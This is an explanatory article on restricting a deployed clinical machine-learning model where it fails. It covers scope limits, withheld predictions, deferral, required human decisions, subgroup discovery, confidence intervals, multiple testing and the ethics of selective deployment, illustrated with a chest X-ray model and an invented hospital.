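# Restricting a deployed AI model where it is known to fail: scope limits, withheld predictions and required human decisions

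## What it means to restrict a model to the cases it can handle

A machine-learning model is software that derives rules from past examples and applies them to new cases. Organisations that deploy one often learn, from their own tests or someone else's, that it works badly for certain people, inputs or conditions. They may withdraw the model or pay for a better one. If it is useful in other cases, they may instead keep it and restrict it, which means changing what it may do, or what its users see, in the cases where it fails.

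Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray and tested it on 22,281 films. It classified 87% of them correctly. But in one group of films, where men with a high body mass index (weight relative to height) were unusually common, the model detected only about one enlarged heart in ten. This failure did not show in the group's accuracy, which was 89% because most people in the group had normal hearts. The researchers suggest that a hospital could flag such patients for manual assessment instead of relying on the model.

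A group like this is a failure region, meaning a describable set of cases in which the model's errors are unacceptably frequent or nobody has measured them. For example, if the test data contained no children, then children are a failure region until someone tests the model on them. The operating scope is the set of cases and conditions in which the organisation permits the model's use. A case can be in both the operating scope and a failure region, and a restriction is any rule for handling such cases.

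### An invented hospital and its numbers

Imagine a hospital that takes 1,000 chest films a week and runs every one of them through such a model. Of these films, 32 come from men with a high BMI, and 8% of those men have an enlarged heart. These figures are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic small. They give two or three enlarged hearts a week among the men, or about 133 in a year's 1,664 films. Suppose also that the model does as badly for them as it did in the worst-served group above, catching 10% of enlarged hearts and correctly clearing 95% of normal ones. A year's results for the men would then look like this:

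| | Enlarged heart | Normal heart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the film | 13 | 77 | 90 |
| Model does not flag it | 120 | 1,454 | 1,574 |
| Total | 133 | 1,531 | 1,664 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 13 of 133, or 10%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, here 1,454 of 1,531, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all people the model classifies correctly, here 1,467 of 1,664, or 88%. A program that never flagged anyone would reach 92% accuracy in this group while finding no enlarged hearts, so accuracy is a poor guide when a condition is uncommon.

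Positive predictive value is the probability that a flag is right, which is what a radiologist needs to know when one appears. In the table it is 13 out of 90, about one in seven. This figure depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity, more than half of the flags would be right in a clinic where 40% of the men had enlarged hearts. A man in this group has an 8% chance of an enlarged heart before the model runs and a 7.6% chance if the model leaves his film unflagged. The negative result therefore provides almost no information, although it looks the same on the screen as any other negative.

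These problems also occur in real hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning model made by the records company Epic. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone independent checked it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%), and about 88% of its alerts were false (positive predictive value 12%). Clinicians had not recognised this in routine use, and Sánchez points out that they could hardly have done so, because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot see performance across a population.

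Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a threshold. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be for a film to be flagged. Bissoto and colleagues used 0.5. Another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with an enlarged heart gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the chest X-ray test it was 0.86 overall and 0.77 in the badly served group. This is a real decline, but much smaller than the fall in sensitivity from 47% to 10%, which suggests that the choice of threshold is part of the problem for these patients. A lower threshold would catch more of their enlarged hearts but also produce more false alarms.

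Calibration is how closely the model's scores match actual frequencies when the hospital reads them as probabilities. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 films a probability of 20%, about 20 show an enlarged heart. A model may be well calibrated over all 1,000 weekly films and still give the 32 men an average of 3% when the true figure is 8%, because overestimates elsewhere cancel the error. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and lists among the essentials for any report AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness that weights the two kinds of mistake by their consequences. To restrict the model, the hospital needs such figures for the failure region separately, at the threshold it uses.

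### Automation bias

Even a radiologist who looks at every film may overlook what the model missed, because people can read films differently when a machine has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output when it is wrong, even against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, uses the standard definition from earlier research, which covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out. The missed enlarged hearts would lead to omission errors. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, calls this case "AI Omission Trust", in which clinicians take a missing alert or a low-risk score as active reassurance.

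The experiments Sánchez reviews include examples of both. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of films rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Another experiment tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers over 60 examinations. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammogram reading with AI, concludes that hospitals should set thresholds for assisted reading with these misses in mind.

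Applying the second result to the invented hospital gives a sense of scale, though that result comes from breast cancer and nobody has measured the same effect for enlarged hearts. Each year the model fails to flag 120 enlarged hearts among the men. Radiologists working alone would miss about 35 of them, while radiologists who had seen the model's negative result would miss about 73. The 38 additional missed cases would be harm caused by showing the output, beyond any failure to help.

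The true difference might be much smaller. Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a hospital would normally see, and the first used made-up suggestions with no patient at risk. They show that wrong suggestions can mislead skilled readers, but not how often this happens in daily work. Wrong advice from people can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians did about as badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert. Training does not seem to remove the problem. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), physicians who received wrong advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy in a randomised trial, despite 20 hours of teaching about AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the teaching may still have helped somewhat.

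### Scope limits, suppression, deferral, required decisions and overrides

A hospital that wants to protect the 32 men has several means available, which people often confuse because one tends to lead to another.

A scope limit stops the model from processing certain cases. The software that routes the films could check each patient's sex and BMI and send the men's films straight to the radiologists, so the model never scores them.

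Under suppression, the model still runs, but the hospital withholds its prediction or lowers the confidence attached to it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated withholding predictions using emergency-department records. One model estimated outcomes such as whether an arriving patient would die or need intensive care. A second model, the auditor, predicted which estimates were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the simulation hid those from the clinician. An auditor model is attractive where nobody can describe the cases the first model gets wrong with a rule as simple as one based on sex and BMI. Suppression also lets the hospital later compare the hidden prediction with the diagnosis, whereas a scope limit produces no evidence on whether the model has improved.

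People use the phrase "confidence suppression" both for hiding a prediction and for lowering its stated confidence. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) uses it in the second sense. Half of each training batch consists of artificial, unfamiliar inputs, and for these a "confidence suppression loss" trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers. With ten possible answers, each would ideally get 10%, and a user would see that the model has no basis for choosing. But if the model only classifies a heart as enlarged or normal, each answer would ideally get 50%, and a radiologist could well read a 50% chance of an enlarged heart as a serious warning. The user still sees an output when its confidence is lowered, so anyone who buys a product with "confidence suppression" should ask whether it hides predictions or only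 lowers their confidence.

Deferral means passing a case to a person because a restriction has kept the model from deciding or advising on it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from customer service, where the payments company Klarna requires its AI to hand over to a human when its confidence drops below a set limit. Researchers often use "deferral" and "selective prediction" for the whole arrangement of withholding an output and asking a person instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way, and the clinicians in its experiment saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a prediction. Withholding an output and asking a person are worth distinguishing because a hospital can hide a score without telling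 anyone, and because the message itself may affect people. Clinicians in that experiment left more conditions untreated after seeing the message than they did with no AI involved.

A required human decision goes further by stopping a case until a specified kind of person has decided it, whether or not the model has produced an output. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight in the EU's AI Act, has an example from outside medicine. When a system identifies people remotely by face or other bodily features, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the rule is disproportionate under the law. The obligation is not yet in force; the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the date for this category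 of high-risk systems.

An override is a person's decision to set aside the model's output, and the term also covers the authority and technical means to do so. The same article requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Unlike the measures above, an override works only if somebody notices that the output is wrong, and automation bias makes people least likely to notice this in the region where the model fails. A hospital that responds to a known failure by reminding radiologists that they may disagree with the model has therefore not restricted it.

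For one of the 32 films, the differences look like this:

| | Does the model score the film? | What the radiologist meets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limit | No | A film without a score |
| Suppression (withholding) | Yes | A film whose score the software hides |
| Deferral | Either | A film with a notice that the model gives no advice on it |
| Required human decision | Either | A report that cannot go out before a senior radiologist signs it |
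| Override | Yes | A visible score, which the radiologist rejects |

A restriction can be measured by its coverage and its number of leaks. Coverage is the share of cases for which the hospital still uses the model's output. If a scope limit catches all 32 films, coverage is 968 in 1,000, or 96.8%. A leak is a case inside the failure region that the restriction misses. Suppose that four of the men have no BMI on file and the routing software lets their films through to the model. Coverage then rises to 97.2%, but the apparent improvement consists entirely of four leaks a week.

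### The order of the work

Someone first checks that each suspected failure is real and describes it precisely enough for software or staff to recognise the next such case. The hospital then chooses a restriction that suits the failure and builds it into the system, so that it does not depend on anyone's memory. It also decides who will receive the cases the model no longer handles and how much time they will have for them. A restriction record states each restriction, its evidence, its owner and the test for lifting it. While the restriction stands, the hospital monitors restricted cases that get through and the effects on patients and staff. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a similar chain of control points for health care, each with an accountable owner, something to measure and a response agreed in advance. For example, when errors in a subgroup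 pass the agreed limit, the model's owner and the hospital restrict its use and investigate. If the model's output causes serious delays further on, the clinical service may use the model for a narrower range of patients. Nobody has yet tested their scheme prospectively, and they leave the numerical limits to each hospital because an acceptable error rate depends on the patients, the staffing and what would happen without the model.

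## Turning test results into a list that can be acted on

Suppose testers tell a hospital that its model does worse in obese patients. Before the hospital can restrict the model's use, it needs to know who counts as obese, how many such patients were in the test, how much worse the model did, and whether it missed disease or raised false alarms. The hospital therefore records each finding as a list entry with five pieces of information.

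The membership rule determines which cases belong to the failure region. Software or staff must be able to apply it when a case arrives, using the information available then. Diagnoses are often not available that early. A hospital that takes them from billing codes, for example, usually won't have them until after discharge, which is too late to apply the rule to a patient in the emergency department.

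The entry also gives the number of cases behind the finding and the error rate with its confidence interval, the range of true rates that are plausible given the test results. For missed disease, only people who have the disease count as cases, so 500 films that include 40 enlarged hearts give a sample of 40. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this point in *KAISEN* about comparisons of sensitivity between patient groups.

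It matters whether a model's errors are misses or false alarms, and accuracy combines the two. In the chest X-ray test by Bissoto and colleagues, accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% overall. The model caught a larger share of the enlarged hearts in Black patients (60% against 47%) but also wrongly flagged more of the normal ones (11% against 6%). A hospital that took the lower accuracy as a sign of underdiagnosis and lowered the threshold for these patients would cause even more false alarms.

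Finally, each entry has a status: shown to fail, never tested, or failing for unknown reasons. People easily leave untested groups off the list because there is no test result to record. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI and found that 90% defined their groups by demographic variables such as sex or race, while only 14% used clinical ones. They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals, asking among other things who was more likely to be harmed. The answers yielded eleven at-risk groups, mostly defined by socioeconomic or clinical factors. Such interviews cannot show that a model fails, but they are an easy way to find groups to list as "never tested".

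A test that finds no problem may also be inconclusive. Roy and colleagues observe that the result looks the same whether there is no gap, the testers looked at the wrong characteristics, or the group was too small to reveal a gap. A group with too few cases should stay on the list as never tested.

### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

A hospital can easily test a model on the groups that its records already describe. To find other groups, researchers use subgroup discovery (also called slice discovery), in which an algorithm clusters similar cases and the researchers measure the model's performance on each cluster.

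Bissoto and colleagues did this with 223,228 chest films from CheXpertPlus, a public collection with unusually rich patient records. They trained their model on 80% of the films, used half of the rest to form the groups and measured performance on the other half. Their method is a simplified version of the DOMINO algorithm. CLIP, an image model trained on everyday pictures, first converts each film into a long list of numbers, so that similar-looking films get similar numbers. The researchers shorten this list and add the heart model's own prediction. The algorithm then treats the films as a mixture of 15 overlapping clouds of points, a number the researchers chose, and assigns each film to the cloud it most probably came from. The original DOMINO also uses the correct diagnoses. Because the simplified version leaves them out, it can place a new patient's film in a group before anyone knows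 the diagnosis.

The researchers compared the resulting groups, labelled A0 to A14, with 17 groups taken from the records, such as women, people over 60 and films showing tubes or other devices:

| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Films per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
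| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from that of all other films | 6 | 7 |

Nobody knows the true groups in real data, and *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another discovery method, notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate such methods. Bissoto and colleagues therefore also planted two artificial marks in a copy of the films, and their method separated all four combinations of marks. This was a fairly easy test because they had designed the marks to have a strong effect.

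A hospital would want to repair or replace a model with an overall sensitivity of only 47% before considering restrictions on its use, so these results illustrate a method rather than a usable product.

### A cluster and its description can differ

The model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts in group A0, which is described as "High BMI, males". Results for patients grouped by recorded BMI or sex do not support that description. Sensitivity was 47% among the 711 films from patients with a BMI above 40, the same as overall, and 48% among men.

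The model is unlikely to fail severely only in men with a BMI above 40, although the researchers do not report results for that group. Suppose men account for half of the enlarged hearts in this BMI range. If the model caught only 10% of the men's, it would have to catch 84% of the women's to reach the 47% reported for both sexes combined. Across the whole test, it caught 46% of women's.

The description is also much looser than it sounds. The researchers attached a characteristic to a group if it was significantly more common there and the difference passed a modest minimum size, so a group qualifies as "male" when about 73% of its films come from men, compared with 59% in the full test set. A4 and A14 share the description "Support devices, unknown", but their sensitivities are 39% and 15%. When the researchers repeated the exercise with an image model trained on biomedical data, they found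 no group linked to BMI. They did find a group described as "Older patients" with a sensitivity of 17%, but the sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 45%.

These figures are a reason for caution about the manual assessment that Bissoto and colleagues suggest for men with a high BMI. The invented hospital relied on that description without checking it when it singled out 32 films a week. It should first have tested the rule by collecting films from all men above a chosen BMI and measuring the model's sensitivity in them. If the sensitivity were near 47%, the rule would deny those men useful output and leave most of A0 unprotected.

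In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often such descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli, and asked them to describe where the model went wrong. The researchers then gathered other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from DOMINO, 49% for groups from a second algorithm and 35% for a random selection of errors.

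A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer, and all three people who saw the same group agreed on a description only a quarter of the time. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a larger group on which the model does reasonably well. Something similar may have happened with A0. The method used the model's predictions, though not the diagnoses, so it could have grouped together the heavier men to whom the model gave low scores.

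### Methods that produce rules directly

If the relevant characteristics are already in the record, a hospital can use a method that produces rules. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) examined a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. Their program first finds the tenth of patients for whom the model does worst, judging by those characteristics. It then learns if-then rules, with up to three characteristics each, that distinguish this tenth from everyone else, and keeps the rules that pick out significantly poor performance. Of the thirteen rules it kept, the one with the worst performance covered 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.986 overall.

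Rules written to describe a group match it only imperfectly. At a setting where the learned rules recognised 80% of the worst tenth, they correctly excluded 86% of the other patients. Out of 1,000 patients, they would catch 80 of the 100 in the worst tenth and wrongly include more than 120 others. The hospital therefore has to measure the model's errors among the patients the rules select, who may be quite different from the group the rules were meant to describe.

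An exhaustive search is more thorough but harder to use. Subbaswamy and colleagues ran one over 34,716 combinations of characteristics. It returned 748 poorly served groups, many of which overlapped heavily, including all thirteen that their own method had found. In simulated data with one planted failure, the exhaustive search found the failure 95% of the time and their method found it 83% of the time. Neither method can find a group that is missing from the test data.

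Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, grow a decision tree instead. At each branch, their program finds the characteristic along which predicted and actual outcomes diverge most. It shuffles the data 500 times to estimate how much divergence chance alone would produce, and stops if the real divergence is not clearly larger. Applied to a model of deaths after a heart attack, the tree identified 5,013 patients from outside the United States with no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long time to relief, whose risk the model had underestimated. The tree branched differently when the researchers used sensitivity or positive predictive value instead of calibration, so a hospital should choose which error it cares about before searching.

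### Groups defined by the model's own score

Group A5 had the lowest accuracy in the chest X-ray test, at 61%. Its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%, so the model flagged almost every film in it. But the algorithm forms groups partly from the model's predictions, and A5 consists largely of films the model scored as positive. Almost every normal heart in such a group is a false alarm, so the low specificity mostly reflects how the group was formed.

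How often the flags are right matters more, and it can be estimated from the published figures. An accuracy of 61% with that sensitivity and specificity implies that about 61% of the films in A5 show an enlarged heart. Out of 1,000 films in A5, the model would correctly flag about 603 and wrongly flag about 380, a positive predictive value of 61%. In the full test set, where about 15% of films show an enlarged heart, it would correctly flag 70 out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 51, a positive predictive value of 58%. A flag in A5 is therefore no less trustworthy than a flag elsewhere. A5 holds very roughly 1,000 films, judging by the width of its intervals, so a hospital that withheld the model's output there would lose something like 600 of its roughly 1,560 correct flags.

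A5 has the lowest AUROC, 0.67, so the scores are little help in identifying which of its films are false alarms. The low AUROC is partly expected, because the group's scores are all high.

The same effect can make sensitivity look worse than it is. The model caught only 17% of enlarged hearts in A11, a group described by the model's negative predictions, but by the same arithmetic about 8% of the unflagged films there show an enlarged heart, compared with 9% overall. In A0, the model finds almost none of the disease, but its negative results are wrong about 7% of the time, which is no more often than elsewhere. For any group that depends on the score, an entry should include how often flags are right and how often unflagged cases are wrong.

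### Groups without a simple rule

The model caught 22% of enlarged hearts in group A6, and Bissoto and colleagues found no characteristic strongly associated with the group. They recommend that a specialist look through the films for something the records do not capture. If the specialist finds nothing, the hospital can still defer these cases, because the grouping program can determine whether each new film belongs to A6. The program is then the membership rule, and the entry should name its exact version.

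Such a rule has drawbacks. The program needs the heart model's prediction, so the model must process a film before anyone knows whether the film belongs to A6. A radiologist cannot tell by looking at a film whether the program has sorted it correctly. And if the supplier updates the heart model, its predictions change and films may move between groups, so the hospital would have to measure the error rates again.

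### Small samples

Most failure regions contain few cases of disease, and the error rates measured in them are correspondingly uncertain. The interval for A0's sensitivity implies that it contained only 35 to 40 enlarged hearts, of which the model caught about four. This table shows the 95% interval for a measured sensitivity of 10%, using Wilson's method, which Bissoto and colleagues also used:

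| Enlarged hearts tested | Caught | Plausible range for the true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 40 | 4 | 4% to 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. The range also depends on the method used to calculate it. The textbook (Wald) method adds and subtracts a margin based on the measured rate, so if a model catches none of ten enlarged hearts, the interval is 0% to 0%. Wilson's method gives 0% to 28%. In simulations, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found Wald intervals too narrow in groups of fewer than about 100. Only 57 of the 156 clinical subgroups it examined were large enough for its intended comparison.

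Even large studies can have too few cases in their subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For one make of X-ray machine, with 35 cases, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than the human arm's, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart ultrasound, the interval for one model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each diagnostic class) was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for other groups. An interval 100 points wide contains no information, so a hospital should treat a group with that result as untested.

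A statistically insignificant difference in performance between groups does not show that a model is safe to use for a particular group. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and calling two groups comparable only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. Good results for a group can also partly reflect its patients' characteristics. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that seemed to work better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample. The advantage shrank when the researchers compared Black and white patients with similar characteristics.

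### False alarms from searching many groups

When enough groups are tested, some will look bad by chance. If a model performs equally well in 15 independent groups and each is tested at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Testing the 34,716 combinations in the exhaustive search at the same level would produce about 1,700 false alarms if there were no real differences.

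Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest films by their balance of coarse and fine detail, then compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes and disease proportions. The model's AUROC varied more between the groups based on detail, sometimes nearly twice as much, so the grouping had captured more than chance variation. But AUROC also varied between the random groups, so a wide range across small groups is weak evidence by itself. The same caution applies to the comparison above between discovered and recorded groups, because the discovered groups were mostly much smaller.

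The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a group counts as different only if a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 0.33% of the time. The gap in A0 is well within this limit. If the model really caught 47% of enlarged hearts there, the probability of its catching four or fewer out of 37 would be about three in a million, or 1 in 23,000 after allowing for 15 groups. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the low sensitivity in A0, whether or not the group's description is accurate.

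Over thousands of groups, this correction becomes so strict that it misses real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups, limits the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the groups from the strongest evidence to the weakest and applies a looser threshold further down the list. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined a tool that predicts reoffending. They checked 58 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for false alarm rates more than five percentage points above average, and accepted that 10% of the flags could be false.

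They require stronger evidence to declare a group safe than to flag it. All the bounds they issue must hold at once, with 95% confidence for the whole set. It makes sense for a hospital to do the same, because a false flag somewhat reduces coverage and takes some of the radiologists' time, whereas a group wrongly declared safe keeps receiving bad predictions.

### Confirmation on fresh data

A group picked because it had the worst result will usually look less bad when measured again, since bad luck probably contributed to the first result. For this reason, Neher and Wolfson call the error estimates from their search exploratory. They left a fifth of their patients out of the search, then measured the same groups in those patients. Many of the differences recurred, and the results were more stable when they ignored groups of fewer than 50. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one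 set of films and measured them on another, which removes part of the problem, but A0 is still the lowest of 15 results from a single test.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem in drug trials, where they often report that a treatment works better in some patients than in others. Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, found that researchers rarely tried to confirm statistically significant differences of this kind, and that the differences did not reappear when they tried.

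The best fresh data for a restriction come from the hospital's own patients. The invented hospital sees two or three enlarged hearts a week among its 32 films, so collecting 100 would take about nine months. Running the model on archived films with known diagnoses would be faster, and the hospital can provisionally restrict the model's use for this group in the meantime. The hospital should write down the rule, the threshold and the error rate that would count as a failure before it looks at the results.

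If the films in the chest X-ray test were the hospital's own, three of its entries might look like this, with the counts estimated from the published intervals:

| Membership rule | Enlarged hearts tested | Share missed (95% interval) | Direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grouping program assigns the film to A0 | About 37 | 89% (75% to 96%) | Misses | Shown to fail, awaiting confirmation |
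| Male, BMI above 40 | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | Never tested |
| The grouping program assigns the film to A6 | About 400 | 78% (74% to 82%) | Misses | Failing for unknown reasons |

The hospital also has to decide which entry to address first. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) selects which groups to display by combining the strength of the evidence with the size of the gap. The hospital's decision should also take into account how many patients are affected. A0 has a higher error rate than A6, but the model missed more than 300 enlarged hearts in A6 and about 33 in A0.

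## Choosing a restriction for each failure region

For each entry on its list, the hospital has to decide how strictly to restrict the model. A stricter restriction prevents more bad predictions, but it also takes useful output away from patients, sometimes including those for whom the model works well.

### Six options, from strictest to mildest

| Option | What the hospital does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
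| Delay | Keeps the model from everyone until it works for everyone | Patients the model serves well go without it |
| Exclusion (a scope limit) | Uses the model, but not on cases in the failure region | Patients in the region lose any benefit, and the hospital learns nothing more about the model's performance there |
| Withholding (suppression) | Runs the model on these cases but hides its predictions | Patients in the region lose any benefit, and the hospital must run and maintain a model nobody sees |
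| Required human decision | Stops each case until a named kind of person has decided it | Staff time, and delay for patients |
| Changed threshold | Flags cases in the region at a lower or higher score | More false alarms or more misses |
| Warning | Tells users that the model is unreliable for these cases | Bad predictions still reach the users |

The order is approximate. A required human decision can protect patients about as well as withholding the prediction if the person decides before seeing the model's output, but probably much less well if they see the output first. Some options are unavailable for some regions. For example, the hospital can withhold predictions for group A6 but cannot exclude the group's films, because it needs the model's predictions to recognise them.

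Changing the threshold is the only option meant to make the output itself more useful to the affected patients. Sweden's bowel-cancer screening does this without AI. Its stool test measures the level of blood, which tends to be lower in women, so a woman's test counts as positive at 40 micrograms per gram and a man's at 80. Detection has become more equal between the sexes, but more colonoscopies find nothing.

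In the invented hospital, the model flags 13 of the 133 enlarged hearts that occur each year among men with a high BMI, along with 77 normal ones. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 60% and reduced specificity to 80%, the model would flag 80 enlarged hearts and 306 normal ones, adding more than three false alarms for each additional correct flag. If the model's AUROC in this group is near 0.5, changing the threshold would not help.

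*From bedside to bench* (2026) suggests that separate thresholds may sometimes be a better remedy than changing the modelling, because some modelling strategies meant to reduce inequality have increased it. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) adds that a changed threshold needs a clinical justification and should not hide poor data about a group.

Warnings come last in the table, as they do in safety engineering. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacture, and only then rely on safety information and training. A scope limit in the routing software resembles a safe design, because the model makes no prediction that could mislead anyone. Software that hides a score or blocks an unsigned report is a protective measure.

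The restrictions are in this order because a warning depends on people every time. Suppose 90% of the radiologists on duty have read the warning, they remember it for 80% of the relevant films, and when they remember it, they disregard the output 70% of the time. The warning then works for about half of the films. Routing software that misses four of the 32 weekly films, as in the earlier example, works for 88%, including those that a tired or temporary radiologist reads at night.

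The strictest restriction is not always the safest. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control introduces new risks, and excluding patients from the model's scope introduces one whenever they would have fared better with the model.

### Comparison with the care patients would get without the model

Suppose that 80 patients in a failure region have a disease and that clinicians who use the model find 52 of them, or 65%. Outside the region, clinicians with the model find 90%. The hospital might conclude that it should withhold the model in this region, but it first needs to know how many of the 80 the clinicians would find alone. Here are two possible answers:

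| | Found by clinicians alone | Found with the model | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 8 more patients found |
| Second region | 40 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 12 fewer patients found |

The hospital should withhold the model in the first region. In the second region, the model's performance is just as poor relative to its results elsewhere, but these patients are hard to diagnose by any method, and excluding them would lose 12 findings.

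Some proposals use the performance gap between groups as the test. *The future of multimorbidity management in the older adults* (2026) recommends that a model be approved for clinical use only if its performance differs between groups by less than a set limit, such as 5%. This rule would block the model in both regions. It would also approve a model if clinicians using it found 52 of every 80 patients in every group, even if they would have found 60 without it. A large gap is a good reason to investigate a group, but the hospital can't decide from the gap alone whether to take the model away.

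The comparison also has to include unnecessary scans. If the model in the second region also sent 60 healthy people for a heart scan, the hospital would gain 12 findings, with five unnecessary scans for each. That may be acceptable if the scan is a painless ultrasound but unacceptable if it is a procedure that can cause serious complications.

The comparison also needs many patients. If each figure in the table came from a separate group of 80 patients, the 95% interval for the difference in the first region would run from 4 percentage points in the model's favour to 24 points against it. The interval for the second would barely include zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 75% to 65% requires about 330 patients with the disease in each group. A study in which the same radiologists read the same archived films with and without the model's output, some weeks apart, usually needs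 fewer patients.

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, call for mandatory periods of silent evaluation, in which the model runs during real care without influencing it. This would give the hospital the model's own accuracy and the clinicians' results without it. The hospital would still lack results for clinicians using the model, because they would not have seen its output.

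The sensitivities from the breast-screening experiment described earlier give a rough answer for the men in the invented hospital. Radiologists alone would find about 94 of the men's 133 enlarged hearts a year. If they saw the model's output, they would find about 47 of the enlarged hearts it missed and at most all 13 that it flagged, for a total of at most about 60. By this estimate, the men resemble the first region, and the hospital should withhold the predictions.

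### The argument for selective deployment

Excluding a group of patients from a useful technology also raises a question of fairness. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three policies for a model that works badly for people who are scarce in its training data. Under delayed deployment, nobody gets the model until it works for all groups. Under expedited deployment, everybody gets it as long as it works for most. Under selective deployment, only the groups it serves well get it. They defend the selective policy in some cases, and their argument has six premises:

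1. The model would greatly help a large group of patients, who need that help now.
2. It would do a smaller group more harm than good.
3. The developer cannot correct this quickly, because the necessary data do not exist.
4. Releasing the model to everyone would harm the smaller group for the sake of the larger one, which is wrong.
5. Delaying the release would deprive the larger group without improving the care of the smaller one.
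6. It is wrong to deny some people a large benefit merely to keep them level with others, a practice that philosophers call levelling down.

They conclude that the developer should release the model to the larger group and exclude the smaller one for now. The developer should also explain the exclusion openly and urgently collect the missing data, while the health service gives the excluded patients easier access to clinicians.

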